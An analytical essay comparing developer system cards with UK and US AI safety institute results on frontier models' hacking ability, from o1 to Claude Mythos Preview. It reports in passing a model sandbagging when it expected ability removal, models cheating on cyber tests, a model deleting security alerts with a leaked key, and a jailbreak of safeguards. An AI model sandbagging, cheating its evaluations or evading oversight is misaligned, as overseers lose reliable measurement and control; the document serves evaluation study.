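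Both calculations concern how o1 would do on new tasks of the same kind. It is easier to tell whether o1 was better on these particular 40 tasks, because each model attempted each task ten times. o1 solved Permuted in all ten attempts and o1-preview never solved it. If both had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of all ten successes going to o1 would be 1 in 184,756, so the difference on that task is real. The same calculation gives about 10% for Partial Tenacity, which o1 solved three times, and 50% for noisy-crc, which it solved once, but a pass@10 score counts all three tasks as equal gains.

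The same reference model can score differently from one test to the next. Compared with US AISI's November results, the upgraded Sonnet went from 13 solved tasks to 14, the June Sonnet from 14 to 13, and GPT-4o from 12 to 11. o1-preview had the same scores in both reports, possibly because US AISI reused its earlier runs. o1's four-task lead is larger than these one-task shifts, so on balance US AISI's results favor o1, most clearly in cryptography. They are much weaker evidence of whether o1 was better at hacking in general.

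### UK AISI's results

UK AISI ran o1 on its own suite of 47 tasks and found no overall improvement over the best existing model. On tasks at the technical non-expert level, o1 scored 79% at pass@10, compared with 90% for the upgraded Sonnet. If UK AISI used the same 29 non-expert tasks as in November, o1 solved 23 and Sonnet solved 26, a gap small enough to be chance.

US AISI and UK AISI published two different apprentice-level scores for o1 in the same technical report. In the summary of findings, o1 and the upgraded Sonnet both scored 46%. But in UK AISI's detailed results, o1 scored 36% on "13 cybersecurity apprentice level tasks" and Sonnet scored 46%. The institutes' public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, also gives 36% for o1.

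Of the two scores, only 46% is possible with 13 tasks. Six solved tasks give 46% and five give 38%, so no number of solved tasks gives 36%. The 36% may have been copied from o1's score on apprentice-level vulnerability discovery alone, which is also 36%, or calculated as five out of 14, the number of apprentice tasks in the November report. It could also be correct, if the stated number of tasks is wrong. The published documents do not show which score is right. If 46% is right, o1 tied with the upgraded Sonnet at this level. If 36% is right, o1 was somewhat behind.

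UK AISI's detailed results contain at least one other impossible percentage. o1 and both Sonnets are listed with a pass@10 of 60% on three apprentice-level operating-system tasks, but solving two of the three would give 67%. Small differences in this part of the report are therefore hard to rely on.

UK AISI found that, in finding or exploiting vulnerabilities, o1 solved no task that every other model had failed. It also did not solve "trading game", a practitioner-level exploitation task that the upgraded Sonnet solved. o1 solved 60% of the non-expert network operations tasks, compared with 70% for the upgraded Sonnet and 65% for the June version, but these differences were within the margin of error. It failed every apprentice-level task in planning and carrying out attacks, although UK AISI had too few suitable tasks to draw strong conclusions.

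UK AISI published less about how o1 compared with o1-preview, the point on which OpenAI and US AISI disagree. The two models tied in vulnerability discovery at the non-expert level and in exploitation at the apprentice level. UK AISI described o1 as stronger in network operations and named no skill in which o1-preview was ahead. These results mildly support US AISI's finding and do not support OpenAI's.

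The older models' results also changed between the two reports. In November, UK AISI listed four tasks that the upgraded Sonnet solved and the June version failed. By December, the June version had solved at least three of them: "my first pwnie", "XXS Attack" and "SQL Injection 3". It solved "my first pwnie" in one attempt out of ten, the same as the upgraded Sonnet, while o1 failed all ten. A model that solves a task only about one time in ten can easily solve it in one report and fail it in the next, so a list of tasks that only one model solved is weak evidence about ability.

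UK AISI also tried o1-preview outside the automated tasks and found that it could warn a user when a technique might trigger security alerts and suggest ways to avoid those alerts. UK AISI expected o1 to be able to do the same. Most CTFs have no defenders to hide from, so none of the published scores measures this ability.

### Why the measurements differ

The two sides' absolute scores cannot be compared directly. o1 solved 45% of Cybench and 13% of OpenAI's professional set, although both sets come from professional competitions. Most of that gap probably reflects differences between the tasks. Cybench includes a dozen tasks that a human team solved within 20 minutes, while OpenAI removed any that did not require at least two exploitation steps. o1-preview, which both sides also tested, shows a similar gap, with 35% on Cybench and 16% on OpenAI's set. The result that needs explaining is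 that o1 scored higher than o1-preview on Cybench but lower on OpenAI's set.

The mix of tasks could explain part of this difference. The three tasks that only o1 solved in US AISI's test were all in cryptography, which makes up 15 of the 40 Cybench tasks. Cryptography tasks often depend on mathematical reasoning, which OpenAI had trained the o1 models to do. OpenAI's set also includes cryptography, but OpenAI did not publish separate scores for it. If cryptography made up a smaller share of that set, or if the tasks needed more exploitation and less mathematics, o1's advantage might have disappeared. But a different mix would explain a tie better than a lower score for o1.

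OpenAI's tighter limit on each attempt probably also lowered o1's score more than the other models' scores, because o1 kept solving tasks for longer. OpenAI stopped each attempt after 60 rounds of tool use, while US AISI allowed 100 messages with one tool call in each. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power changes both an agent's measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A tighter limit would shrink o1's lead, but there is no obvious reason why it would put o1-preview ahead. OpenAI's two extra attempts per task make little difference.

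The version of the model is a better explanation. OpenAI ran its cyber tests on a near-final version of o1. In a later web edition of the card, OpenAI said that the released version was better at following instructions and formats, but that the earlier results still applied because the changes were incremental and the base model was the same. OpenAI's own results for o1-preview suggest that such changes can matter a great deal. Between the near-final and final versions of that model, the high-school score rose from 26.7% to 43.0% and the professional score from 2.5% to 7.3%.

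The institutes also tested an early version of o1, which had similar problems. US AISI and UK AISI found that it made errors in calling tools and formatting its output, so they changed their prompts, added simple ways for the agent to recover from mistakes, and reran the full set of tests. They warned that a version better suited to tool use might still score higher. Their version also lacked some of the released model's safeguards, while the version OpenAI tested had been through safety training. Refusals could therefore have lowered OpenAI's scores, although OpenAI did not mention them as a cause.

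Formatting errors can make a model look much worse at hacking than it is. A command in the wrong format fails even if the idea behind it is right, and the model may then waste several rounds or give up. OpenAI's explanation that o1-preview was better at following instructions suggests that a similar problem affected OpenAI's own test.

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found strong evidence of the same problem. It ran an earlier version of o1 on a range of multi-step tasks, and OpenAI included the results in the o1 card. With a simple scaffold, o1 appeared to do worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having the system choose among six options at each step. With these changes, o1 did better than Sonnet had with the simple scaffold, and about as well as humans who had two hours per task. Even then, METR estimated that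 about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including cases where o1 used the tools incorrectly.

METR's results show that a modest change of scaffold, the kind that separates OpenAI's result from US AISI's, could reverse o1's apparent ranking. They don't show that o1 was a stronger hacker than Sonnet, because METR's tasks covered general autonomous work, not hacking in particular, and METR gave o1 a better scaffold than the one it used for Sonnet.

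One objection is that o1-preview had tool problems too. According to OpenAI, METR had seen that model struggle with basic scaffolds in September and improve with adapted ones. If a poor scaffold hurt both models equally, their order would not change. The explanation works only if it hurt the near-final o1 more, as OpenAI's statement about instruction-following implies. Two other tests in the card fit this explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, OpenAI used a scaffold that did not rely on o1 running code or editing files itself, and the two models were nearly level at 40.9% and 41.3%. On MLE-bench, where an agent builds machine-learning models over many hours, o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of competitions when given ten attempts, 13 points more than o1.

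The most likely explanation is therefore that o1 was at least as good as o1-preview at solving CTFs, and that OpenAI's setup understated o1's ability. OpenAI could have checked this by running the released version with a scaffold adapted to it, or the near-final version on Cybench, but it published no results from either test.

### Whether Low was the right rating

In the December 2024 blog post *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi argued that OpenAI had published a safety assessment of a weaker model under the name of the one it released. The post quotes an OpenAI employee, who writes as "Roon", saying that the company had run these evaluations on an earlier checkpoint that did not follow instructions as well, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". The blogger suspected that OpenAI had failed to draw out the model's full cyber ability, and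 thought a proper test might have rated it Medium, though probably not High.

The criticism of the procedure is fair. OpenAI said it aimed to test the "worst known case", yet it based the Low rating partly on scores that its own explanation suggests were too low. If o1 fell behind because it didn't follow instructions well, its scores are weaker evidence of how much it could help an attacker who fixed that problem. A Low rating needs evidence about the most the model can do, and OpenAI itself called its results a lower bound.

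The institutes found nothing to show that OpenAI's Low rating was wrong, even though the test behind it was flawed. o1 solved at most about half of UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks and failed all those that involved planning and carrying out an attack. It did not solve any Cybench task that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. Its clearest new ability was solving cryptography puzzles, which is fairly different from breaking into a working network. The upgraded Sonnet, which anyone could already use, did as well or slightly better on UK AISI's tasks, so o1 probably gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere.

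OpenAI's later rating of o3-mini suggests that a higher score would not have changed o1's rating either. In January 2025, o3-mini solved 21% of the professional tasks, compared with 13% for o1, and OpenAI still rated o3-mini Low. OpenAI had fixed or updated fewer than 10% of the tasks in the meantime, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Neither system card states what score would earn a Medium rating, so outsiders cannot tell how close either model came to one.

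The cyber rating also had no effect on whether OpenAI could release o1. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to deploy models rated Medium, and o1 was already Medium overall because of its ratings for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A Medium cyber rating would have drawn attention to the risk and might have led OpenAI to add safeguards against it.

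## Models of 2025, when institute results were rarely published by model

After the o1 report, the two institutes kept testing American models but largely stopped publishing cyber results for individual models. The posts listed on UK AISI's website include no cyber evaluation devoted to one American model between those of o1, in December 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The closest was an early 2026 study in which UK AISI tested seven language models on two cyber ranges. CAISI's published cyber evaluations from this period were of Chinese models, which it compared with American ones.

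UK AISI did name models in some of its other published tests. In November 2025 it published tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an unreleased version of Opus 4.5, but these examined whether the models behaved as intended, not how well they could hack.

The public therefore had to rely on system cards, where the developer decided how much to include. In its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that it had given US AISI early access to test cyber and biological abilities, and UK AISI access to test those areas and autonomy. In the same part of the card, it reported results from three private organizations but none from the institutes.

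One of the three was Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular. o3 solved 16 of the company's 19 easy challenges, 7 of its 13 medium ones and none of its 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. This supports OpenAI's verdict that o3 was below High, but it doesn't show what the institutes found with their own tasks.

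OpenAI publicized other work with the institutes in 2025. According to OpenAI, CAISI chained exploits to compromise AI agents, and UK AISI attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Those tests measure how well a product resists attack rather than how well the model can attack other systems.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025

Anthropic published far more about the cyber abilities of Claude Sonnet 4.5 than it had about those of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year earlier. It had also tried to make the new model better at finding and patching vulnerabilities and at basic penetration testing (authorized attacks that look for weaknesses), because it thought these skills would mostly benefit defenders.

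Two of its tests used public tasks. In CyberGym, the model gets the source code of a real program and a description of a past flaw, and has to write an input that makes the program crash. Sonnet 4.5 reproduced more flaws than any earlier Claude model in the comparison, both with one attempt and with 30. In the single-attempt test, Sonnet 4.5 had a $2 spending limit per attempt, while Claude Opus 4.1, a larger model, had none.

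Anthropic ran 37 of the 40 Cybench tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 solved more than 80% of them, or about 30, when it had 30 attempts at each. Its success rate was roughly 20 percentage points higher than that of earlier models. Only 24 Cybench tasks took the first human team 75 minutes or less, so Sonnet 4.5 must have solved about six or more of the longer ones, which no model US AISI tested in 2024 had solved. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts, since US AISI had allowed ten, but Sonnet 4.5 could clearly solve harder tasks than the 2024 models.

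Anthropic and Irregular built 23 private challenges that were harder than the public puzzles and meant to resemble real attacks more closely. Sonnet 4.5 did better on them than any earlier Claude model, but scored close to zero on the expert-level ones.

Anthropic considered its cyber ranges, developed with Carnegie Mellon University, the most realistic test. Each range contains 25 to 50 machines, and the model has to break in and steal critical data. Earlier work on these ranges had used Incalmo, a program designed to help a model carry out attacks, but Anthropic gave the model only an ordinary command line. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat earlier models on almost every measure, and it stole data from a 30-machine network on which every earlier model had failed. On five other ranges, no model obtained any critical assets.

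Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 could not yet substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic cyberattacks. It gave particular weight to the five ranges the model failed, which it took as a sign of a "critical gap" in the model's ability to run an attack from start to finish mostly by itself. Red teamers, who had tried to get the model to carry out attacks, gave similar feedback.

The verdict fits those results, but it depends on the model's failures, and Anthropic wrote that looser token limits, better scaffolds and repeated attempts might already unlock considerably more ability than its tests had captured. Anthropic also still had no cyber threshold. It released Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, the stricter protections, as a precaution about the model as a whole rather than because of a finding about hacking. Sonnet 4.5 had outperformed Opus 4.1, which already had those protections,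 on many tests.

UK AISI appears in the card but not in the cyber chapter. Anthropic gave the institute an early snapshot of the model on 22 September, and the institute did a preliminary study of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It found that the snapshot's output mentioned being in a test in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1.

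That finding has some bearing on cyber tests, because a model that recognizes a test could hold back. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs that the snapshot deliberately did worse when it had hints that a high score would lead Anthropic to remove the ability. Anthropic checked transcripts from its own capability tests and found no such behavior. There is therefore no particular reason to think Sonnet 4.5 hid its hacking skills, but the check was small, and as of September 2025 no institute had published a score to compare with Anthropic's.

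### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI published its own cyber results in aggregate on 18 December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. For each level of difficulty, UK AISI plotted the best score any model had reached so far against model release dates.

The best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025. This is an average over ten attempts per task, so it is closer to pass@1 than to pass@10. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36% in November 2024, but that was a pass@10 score, which can never be lower than the average over the same attempts. If the tasks were similarly difficult, progress was faster than a rise from 36% to 50% suggests.

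In 2025 UK AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, meaning one that typically needs more than ten years of experience. The UK government's press release understated this as "up to 10 years". Models did worse on longer attacks. UK AISI reported results for the first three of nine flags in one of its cyber ranges. Models were getting better at the easiest of the three, but their success rates on the other two remained low.

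UK AISI warned that all these scores might be too low. When it spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, the model's score on a set of development tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed about 13% as many tokens as before to reach a 25% success rate.

UK AISI did not name any model or company, and said that it wanted to show trends, not compare developers. Without names, readers cannot use its results to confirm or contradict a developer's verdict on a particular model. A line showing the best score so far does not show how models below it scored, and the model on the line could belong to any developer.

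The first success on an expert-level task shows the problem with results that don't name the model. UK AISI later wrote that no model could complete such a task before April 2025, the month in which OpenAI released o3 and judged it to be below High. If o3 was the model that succeeded, OpenAI's critics would have wanted to ask about the result, though one solved task would not have shown that o3 met the definition of High. If it was another developer's model, the result has no bearing on o3.

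The trend is more useful as an upper bound, because no model that UK AISI had tested by a given date scored above the line for that date. The low success rates on the harder range flags therefore mildly support every "below High" verdict of 2025. The trend also shows that developers' verdicts should have been rising.

### How OpenAI's verdict rose

OpenAI rated o3-mini Low on its old scale in early 2025. Under the new framework, it placed o3 below High in April and did the same for GPT-5, publishing the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on 7 August. Irregular tested GPT-5 before its release and found it smarter than earlier models but not yet a dependable tool for attackers.

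OpenAI's tone changed on 18 November, when its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) called the new coding model "very capable" in cybersecurity, kept it below the High threshold, and predicted that models would soon cross it. The main obstacle was consistency. OpenAI argued that an attacker running operations at scale must avoid even occasional repeated mistakes, and the model still made too many on CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications.

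OpenAI and Irregular disagreed about how much this model had improved. In OpenAI's tests it passed six of the eight cyber range scenarios with a reported result, while GPT-5 had failed all four it had a result for. Irregular found it about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly less so. It solved none of six hard challenges, while GPT-5 had solved one. The likely reason for the disagreement is that Irregular had too little time to make full use of "compaction", in which the model summarizes its work so that it can continue beyond its context window, its normal memory limit. OpenAI let the model fill up to ten windows. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group responded by recommending, among other things, that the company ensure outside testers can draw out a model's full ability.

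OpenAI reached the same verdict on the next model in the series, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI again described as very capable but below High.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model treated as High

The change came on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it would apply the safeguards that a High model needs. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing less cautiously that this was the first model that "hits" High.

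OpenAI based the decision on three of its own tests, each linked to a skill it had found in past cyberattacks that did severe harm. Professional-level CTFs covered finding and exploiting flaws, CVE-Bench covered consistency, and OpenAI's Cyber Range covered complete operations. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds, which OpenAI did not publish.

Two of the three results had barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the CTFs and scored 90% against 87% on CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench tasks three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. But OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. If OpenAI meant the CVE-Bench threshold, a few lucky or unlucky attempts could have decided whether a model met it.

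The Cyber Range showed a much larger gain. The table sets those results beside Irregular's average success rates on its own challenges:

| Model | OpenAI's Cyber Range | Irregular: network attacks | Irregular: vulnerabilities | Irregular: evasion | OpenAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 of 15 | 100% | 80% | 53% | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 of 15 | 68% | 75% | 52% | Below High |
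| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 of 15 | 86% | 72% | 53% | Treated as High |

(OpenAI shows no result for GPT-5.2 Thinking on four of the 15 scenarios, so its score may be too low.)

In one of the new successes, GPT-5.3-Codex detected that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, analyzed how it worked and used a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another scenario, the model set off security alerts, found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, and used it to delete the alerts. It failed that scenario after OpenAI fixed the mistake.

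Irregular's results show much less of a jump. GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories, although Irregular used a different scaffold for the comparison. GPT-5.3-Codex also completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as a "conservative deployment posture", which is closer to the card's account than Altman's post is.

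Both government institutes had early access to the model, and this time OpenAI briefly described their work. CAISI ran its automated cyber tests and had its experts use the model to look for unknown bugs in open-source and closed-source software. The model was still producing new results after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work. OpenAI gave no scores from CAISI's tests and did not say how many bugs the experts found or how serious they were.

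OpenAI reported UK AISI's attack on the safeguards but no capability results from the institute. UK AISI took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that, with up to 200 attempts per request, got at least one forbidden answer on 78% of the cyber requests in a set OpenAI supplied.

OpenAI put both accounts in its chapter on safeguards and cited neither as a reason for treating the model as High. It could have given more weight to CAISI's work. One of the two ways a model can qualify as High is by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Finding new bugs in real software is arguably better evidence of that ability than solving CTFs, though it covers only discovery, not exploitation.

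OpenAI also narrowed one consequence of the High rating when a model first reached it. Its framework seemed to require protections against the model's own misbehavior whenever a model with High cyber capability was used internally. In the card, OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the requirement only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust test of that ability. One month later, on 5 March, OpenAI extended the High safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

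### Whether the institutes saw it first

UK AISI's trend and OpenAI's verdicts moved in the same direction, but OpenAI predicted a High model one month before the institute published its Trends Report. OpenAI then treated a model as High seven weeks after the report. UK AISI had seen a model complete an expert-level task earlier in 2025, so its private results may have given developers some warning, though outsiders could not have used them.

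When OpenAI changed its verdict, UK AISI's latest public estimate also showed slower progress than its internal one. The Trends Report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. According to UK AISI's May post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its internal estimate was 4.7 months by February 2026.

### Checking the verdicts afterwards

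In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave results for several older models by name, as comparisons. One chart covers "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was the second-best model, completing 16 steps on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex therefore averaged no more than 16, and none of them ever completed all 32.

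This supports Anthropic's view that Sonnet 4.5 could not run a complete attack alone. It also mildly supports OpenAI's decision to keep its November model below High, provided that "GPT-5.1 Codex" on the chart is the same model or a close relative. The range results suggest that OpenAI was cautious about GPT-5.3-Codex, which could not complete the attack even though the simulated network had no active defenders and was therefore an easier target than the "reasonably hardened" ones in OpenAI's definition. The range does not test the other route to High, which is discovering vulnerabilities.

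The larger token budgets make this a stronger check than the tests of 2024 and most of 2025. UK AISI gave these four models up to 100 million tokens per run on the range, 40 times the 2.5 million it allowed on its easier CTFs. But it ran each model only five times at that budget. A model that finishes the attack in 30% of runs would fail all five about 17% of the time.

o3 remains hard to check. UK AISI's chart of practitioner and expert tasks, where it allowed 50 million tokens, starts with models from August 2025. The chart of easier tasks goes back to 2022, but with the smaller budget, and a score on apprentice-level puzzles says little about whether a model was close to High.

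## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It offered the model to selected partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only, through a program called Project Glasswing. UK AISI published its own test results the same month. This was the first time since o1 that a developer and an institute had both published detailed cyber results for the same American model close to its launch.

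### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks, omitting five because of infrastructure limits. Mythos Preview solved all 35 in each of ten attempts, and Anthropic called the benchmark saturated, meaning that it no longer provided much information about the best models. In US AISI's 2024 tests, every model had failed the 16 tasks that took humans longest. Since Anthropic omitted only five tasks, Mythos Preview must have solved at least 11 of those 16 every time, though it may have seen some of the public solutions in training.

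On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw from a description of it, Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks with one attempt at each, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, this benchmark is probably close to saturated too. The best models can make the programs crash more than 95% of the time, and they lose points when they trigger a different flaw from the one described.

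For a third test, Anthropic used flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla had fixed in Firefox 148. It gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and asked it to develop one into an exploit that could run an attacker's code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic's security researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reports 181 working exploits, compared with two from Opus 4.6 in several hundred attempts. The system card describes 250 attempts, so if both documents cover the same runs, Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time.

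Almost all of the successful runs relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 exploits are not 181 separate discoveries. Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models after Anthropic removed those two flaws. The test also left out Firefox's process sandbox and other defenses that a real attacker would have to get past.

### The search for unknown flaws

Most benchmarks were close to saturation, so Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on zero-days, which a model cannot have memorized because nobody has found them yet. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, they first had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then ran many copies of it, each starting from a different file. A final copy checked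 each report and filtered out trivial ones.

Carlini and colleagues reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. During a connection, OpenBSD keeps a list of the data the other computer has not confirmed receiving. Mythos Preview found two errors in the code that updates this list, and an attacker could combine them by sending a number so far out of range that a comparison overflowed. The system would then write to an invalid address and crash. Carlini and colleagues found this bug and several dozen others in about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total.

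The model could not exploit every flaw it found. It found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but Carlini and colleagues thought the bug would be hard to exploit. It found another bug in software that keeps virtual machines apart but could not produce a working exploit for it. For FreeBSD, another operating system, it wrote a complete exploit that gave an outsider with no login full control of a server.

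Carlini and colleagues said they had identified thousands more vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. This is the boldest claim and the hardest to check, because they withheld the details while over 99% of everything they had found was still unpatched. They published cryptographic hashes for some of the findings, which will let them prove later that they already had the evidence in April.

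Carlini and colleagues also hired security contractors to review 198 of the reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The researchers estimated from this that over a thousand of the remaining flaws were critical. But Anthropic sent the bugs it considered most severe for human review first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample, and the agreement may be lower for the rest.

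### Outside testers in the system card

Anthropic relied on outside testers, whom it did not name, to test attacks on whole networks, which its own cyber tests did not cover. An early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the testers' private cyber ranges, a simulated attack on a company network that they expected to take an expert more than ten hours. It failed to complete a second range that simulated industrial equipment.

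The testers also checked whether the model could break out of a sandbox, the sealed-off environment it runs in. It was very good at exploiting known vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes, but found no new way out of an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox.

The testers concluded that the model could carry out complete attacks on at least small company networks with weak security. UK AISI was probably the source, because this description closely matches its tests and Anthropic said elsewhere in the card that it had given the model to government organizations for cyber testing. If so, Anthropic included an institute's findings in a system card, which it had not done for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but readers could not tell whose they were. The card and the institute's report would also be describing the same experiment, so they could not confirm each other on network attacks.

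### Restricted access and low catastrophic risk

Anthropic concluded in the card that "catastrophic risks remain low", but this covers only the four threats in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which do not include people using the model for cyberattacks. The conclusion is therefore consistent with Anthropic's decision to withhold the model largely because of its cyber abilities.

The policy also reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or to the stability of global systems. A wave of ransomware attacks on hospitals would do great damage but not meet that definition. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic uses a much lower threshold, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. A large cyberattack could plausibly meet it.

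Anthropic said the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. It made no such statement about cyber risk. It restricted access, arguing that the skills that help defenders find and fix flaws would also help attackers exploit them. It gave defenders access first, hoping they could secure important systems before other models with similar abilities became widely available.

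Most of the protection came from Anthropic's choice of partners. Anthropic used classifiers to monitor for misuse, such as writing computer worms, but did not let them block requests because blocking would have interfered with legitimate security work. For general releases of future models with strong cyber skills, it planned to block clearly prohibited uses and, in most cases, riskier dual-purpose ones such as exploit development. On cyber risk, Anthropic therefore judged the model safe enough for partners it had vetted, but not for the general public with the safeguards it had in April.

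### UK AISI's April test

UK AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its expert-level CTFs. The figure is an average over five runs per task, so it is comparable to a pass@1 score. Each run could use up to 50 million tokens, compared with 2.5 million for the two easier levels of CTF.

UK AISI also ran the model on The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move from one machine to another and reverse-engineer software. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

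Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The attempts were more uneven than the average suggests. The three complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps the model completed, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps. That is close to Opus 4.6's average, although the comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out Mythos Preview's best attempts but none of Opus 4.6's. The new model's main advantage was that it sometimes got past the point where it and earlier models usually stopped.

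Three successes in ten attempts also leave the true success rate very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. Even a rate near the bottom of that range could matter if an attacker can try many times and failed attempts have no consequences.

The token budget had a large effect on the result. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published about three months later, reported that no model had finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the institute had kept the 2.5 million limit from its easier CTFs, it would have recorded no complete attacks. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score.

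Mythos Preview did not finish UK AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. UK AISI warned against concluding from this that the model is weak at attacking industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to cross first, so the test showed little about how it would have handled the equipment.

Cheating could also have inflated these scores, for example if a model attacked the test software instead of the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of runs in UK AISI's cyber tests, the lowest rate among five models. UK AISI said in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that staff check transcripts by hand and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating had affected its published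 results.

### Why UK AISI limited its conclusion

UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had access to the network. The institute would not say whether the model could break into well-defended ones.

The first reason was that its ranges had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have. A security team might notice an intruder after a few steps, disconnect the compromised machine and reset the stolen passwords. The model would then have to start again or find another route, and a 32-step attack gives defenders many chances to notice it.

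The second reason was that UK AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The model could scan every machine or try one password after another, and the attack would still count as a success. The result therefore shows whether the model could find a route through the network, but not whether it could do so undetected.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, suggests that this omission matters. It tested frontier AI systems in realistic cyber ranges and found that they left warning signals when facing defenses, struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in, and produced widely different results from run to run. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise argued that cyber tests should include active defenders.

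UK AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. As of late October 2026, no title or summary in its list of posts described results from such a range.

### Which version each result describes

In May, UK AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, and was the first model to complete both ranges. UK AISI said that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its estimates of what the best AI systems can do.

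Epoch AI argues that the scores in UK AISI's April post came from an "early" version of the model, taken from an internal checkpoint, and that Anthropic's partners received a much stronger "April" version on 7 April. The April post had not mentioned that the institute was working with an earlier version, so readers would naturally have assumed that the scores described the partners' model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* also reported that the newer checkpoint went to partners. UK AISI's May post did not say so, so the link between its newer checkpoint and the partners' version rests on those two accounts.

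| Result | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card: Cybench 100%, CyberGym 83%, Firefox test | Final version |
| Unnamed outside testers in the system card | Early version |
| UK AISI in April: 73% of expert tasks, The Last Ones 3 of 10, Cooling Tower unfinished | Earlier checkpoint |
| UK AISI in May: The Last Ones 6 of 10, Cooling Tower 3 of 10 | Newer checkpoint, which partners received according to Epoch AI and The Decoder |
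| UK AISI in May: cyber time horizon | Not stated, but probably the newer checkpoint |
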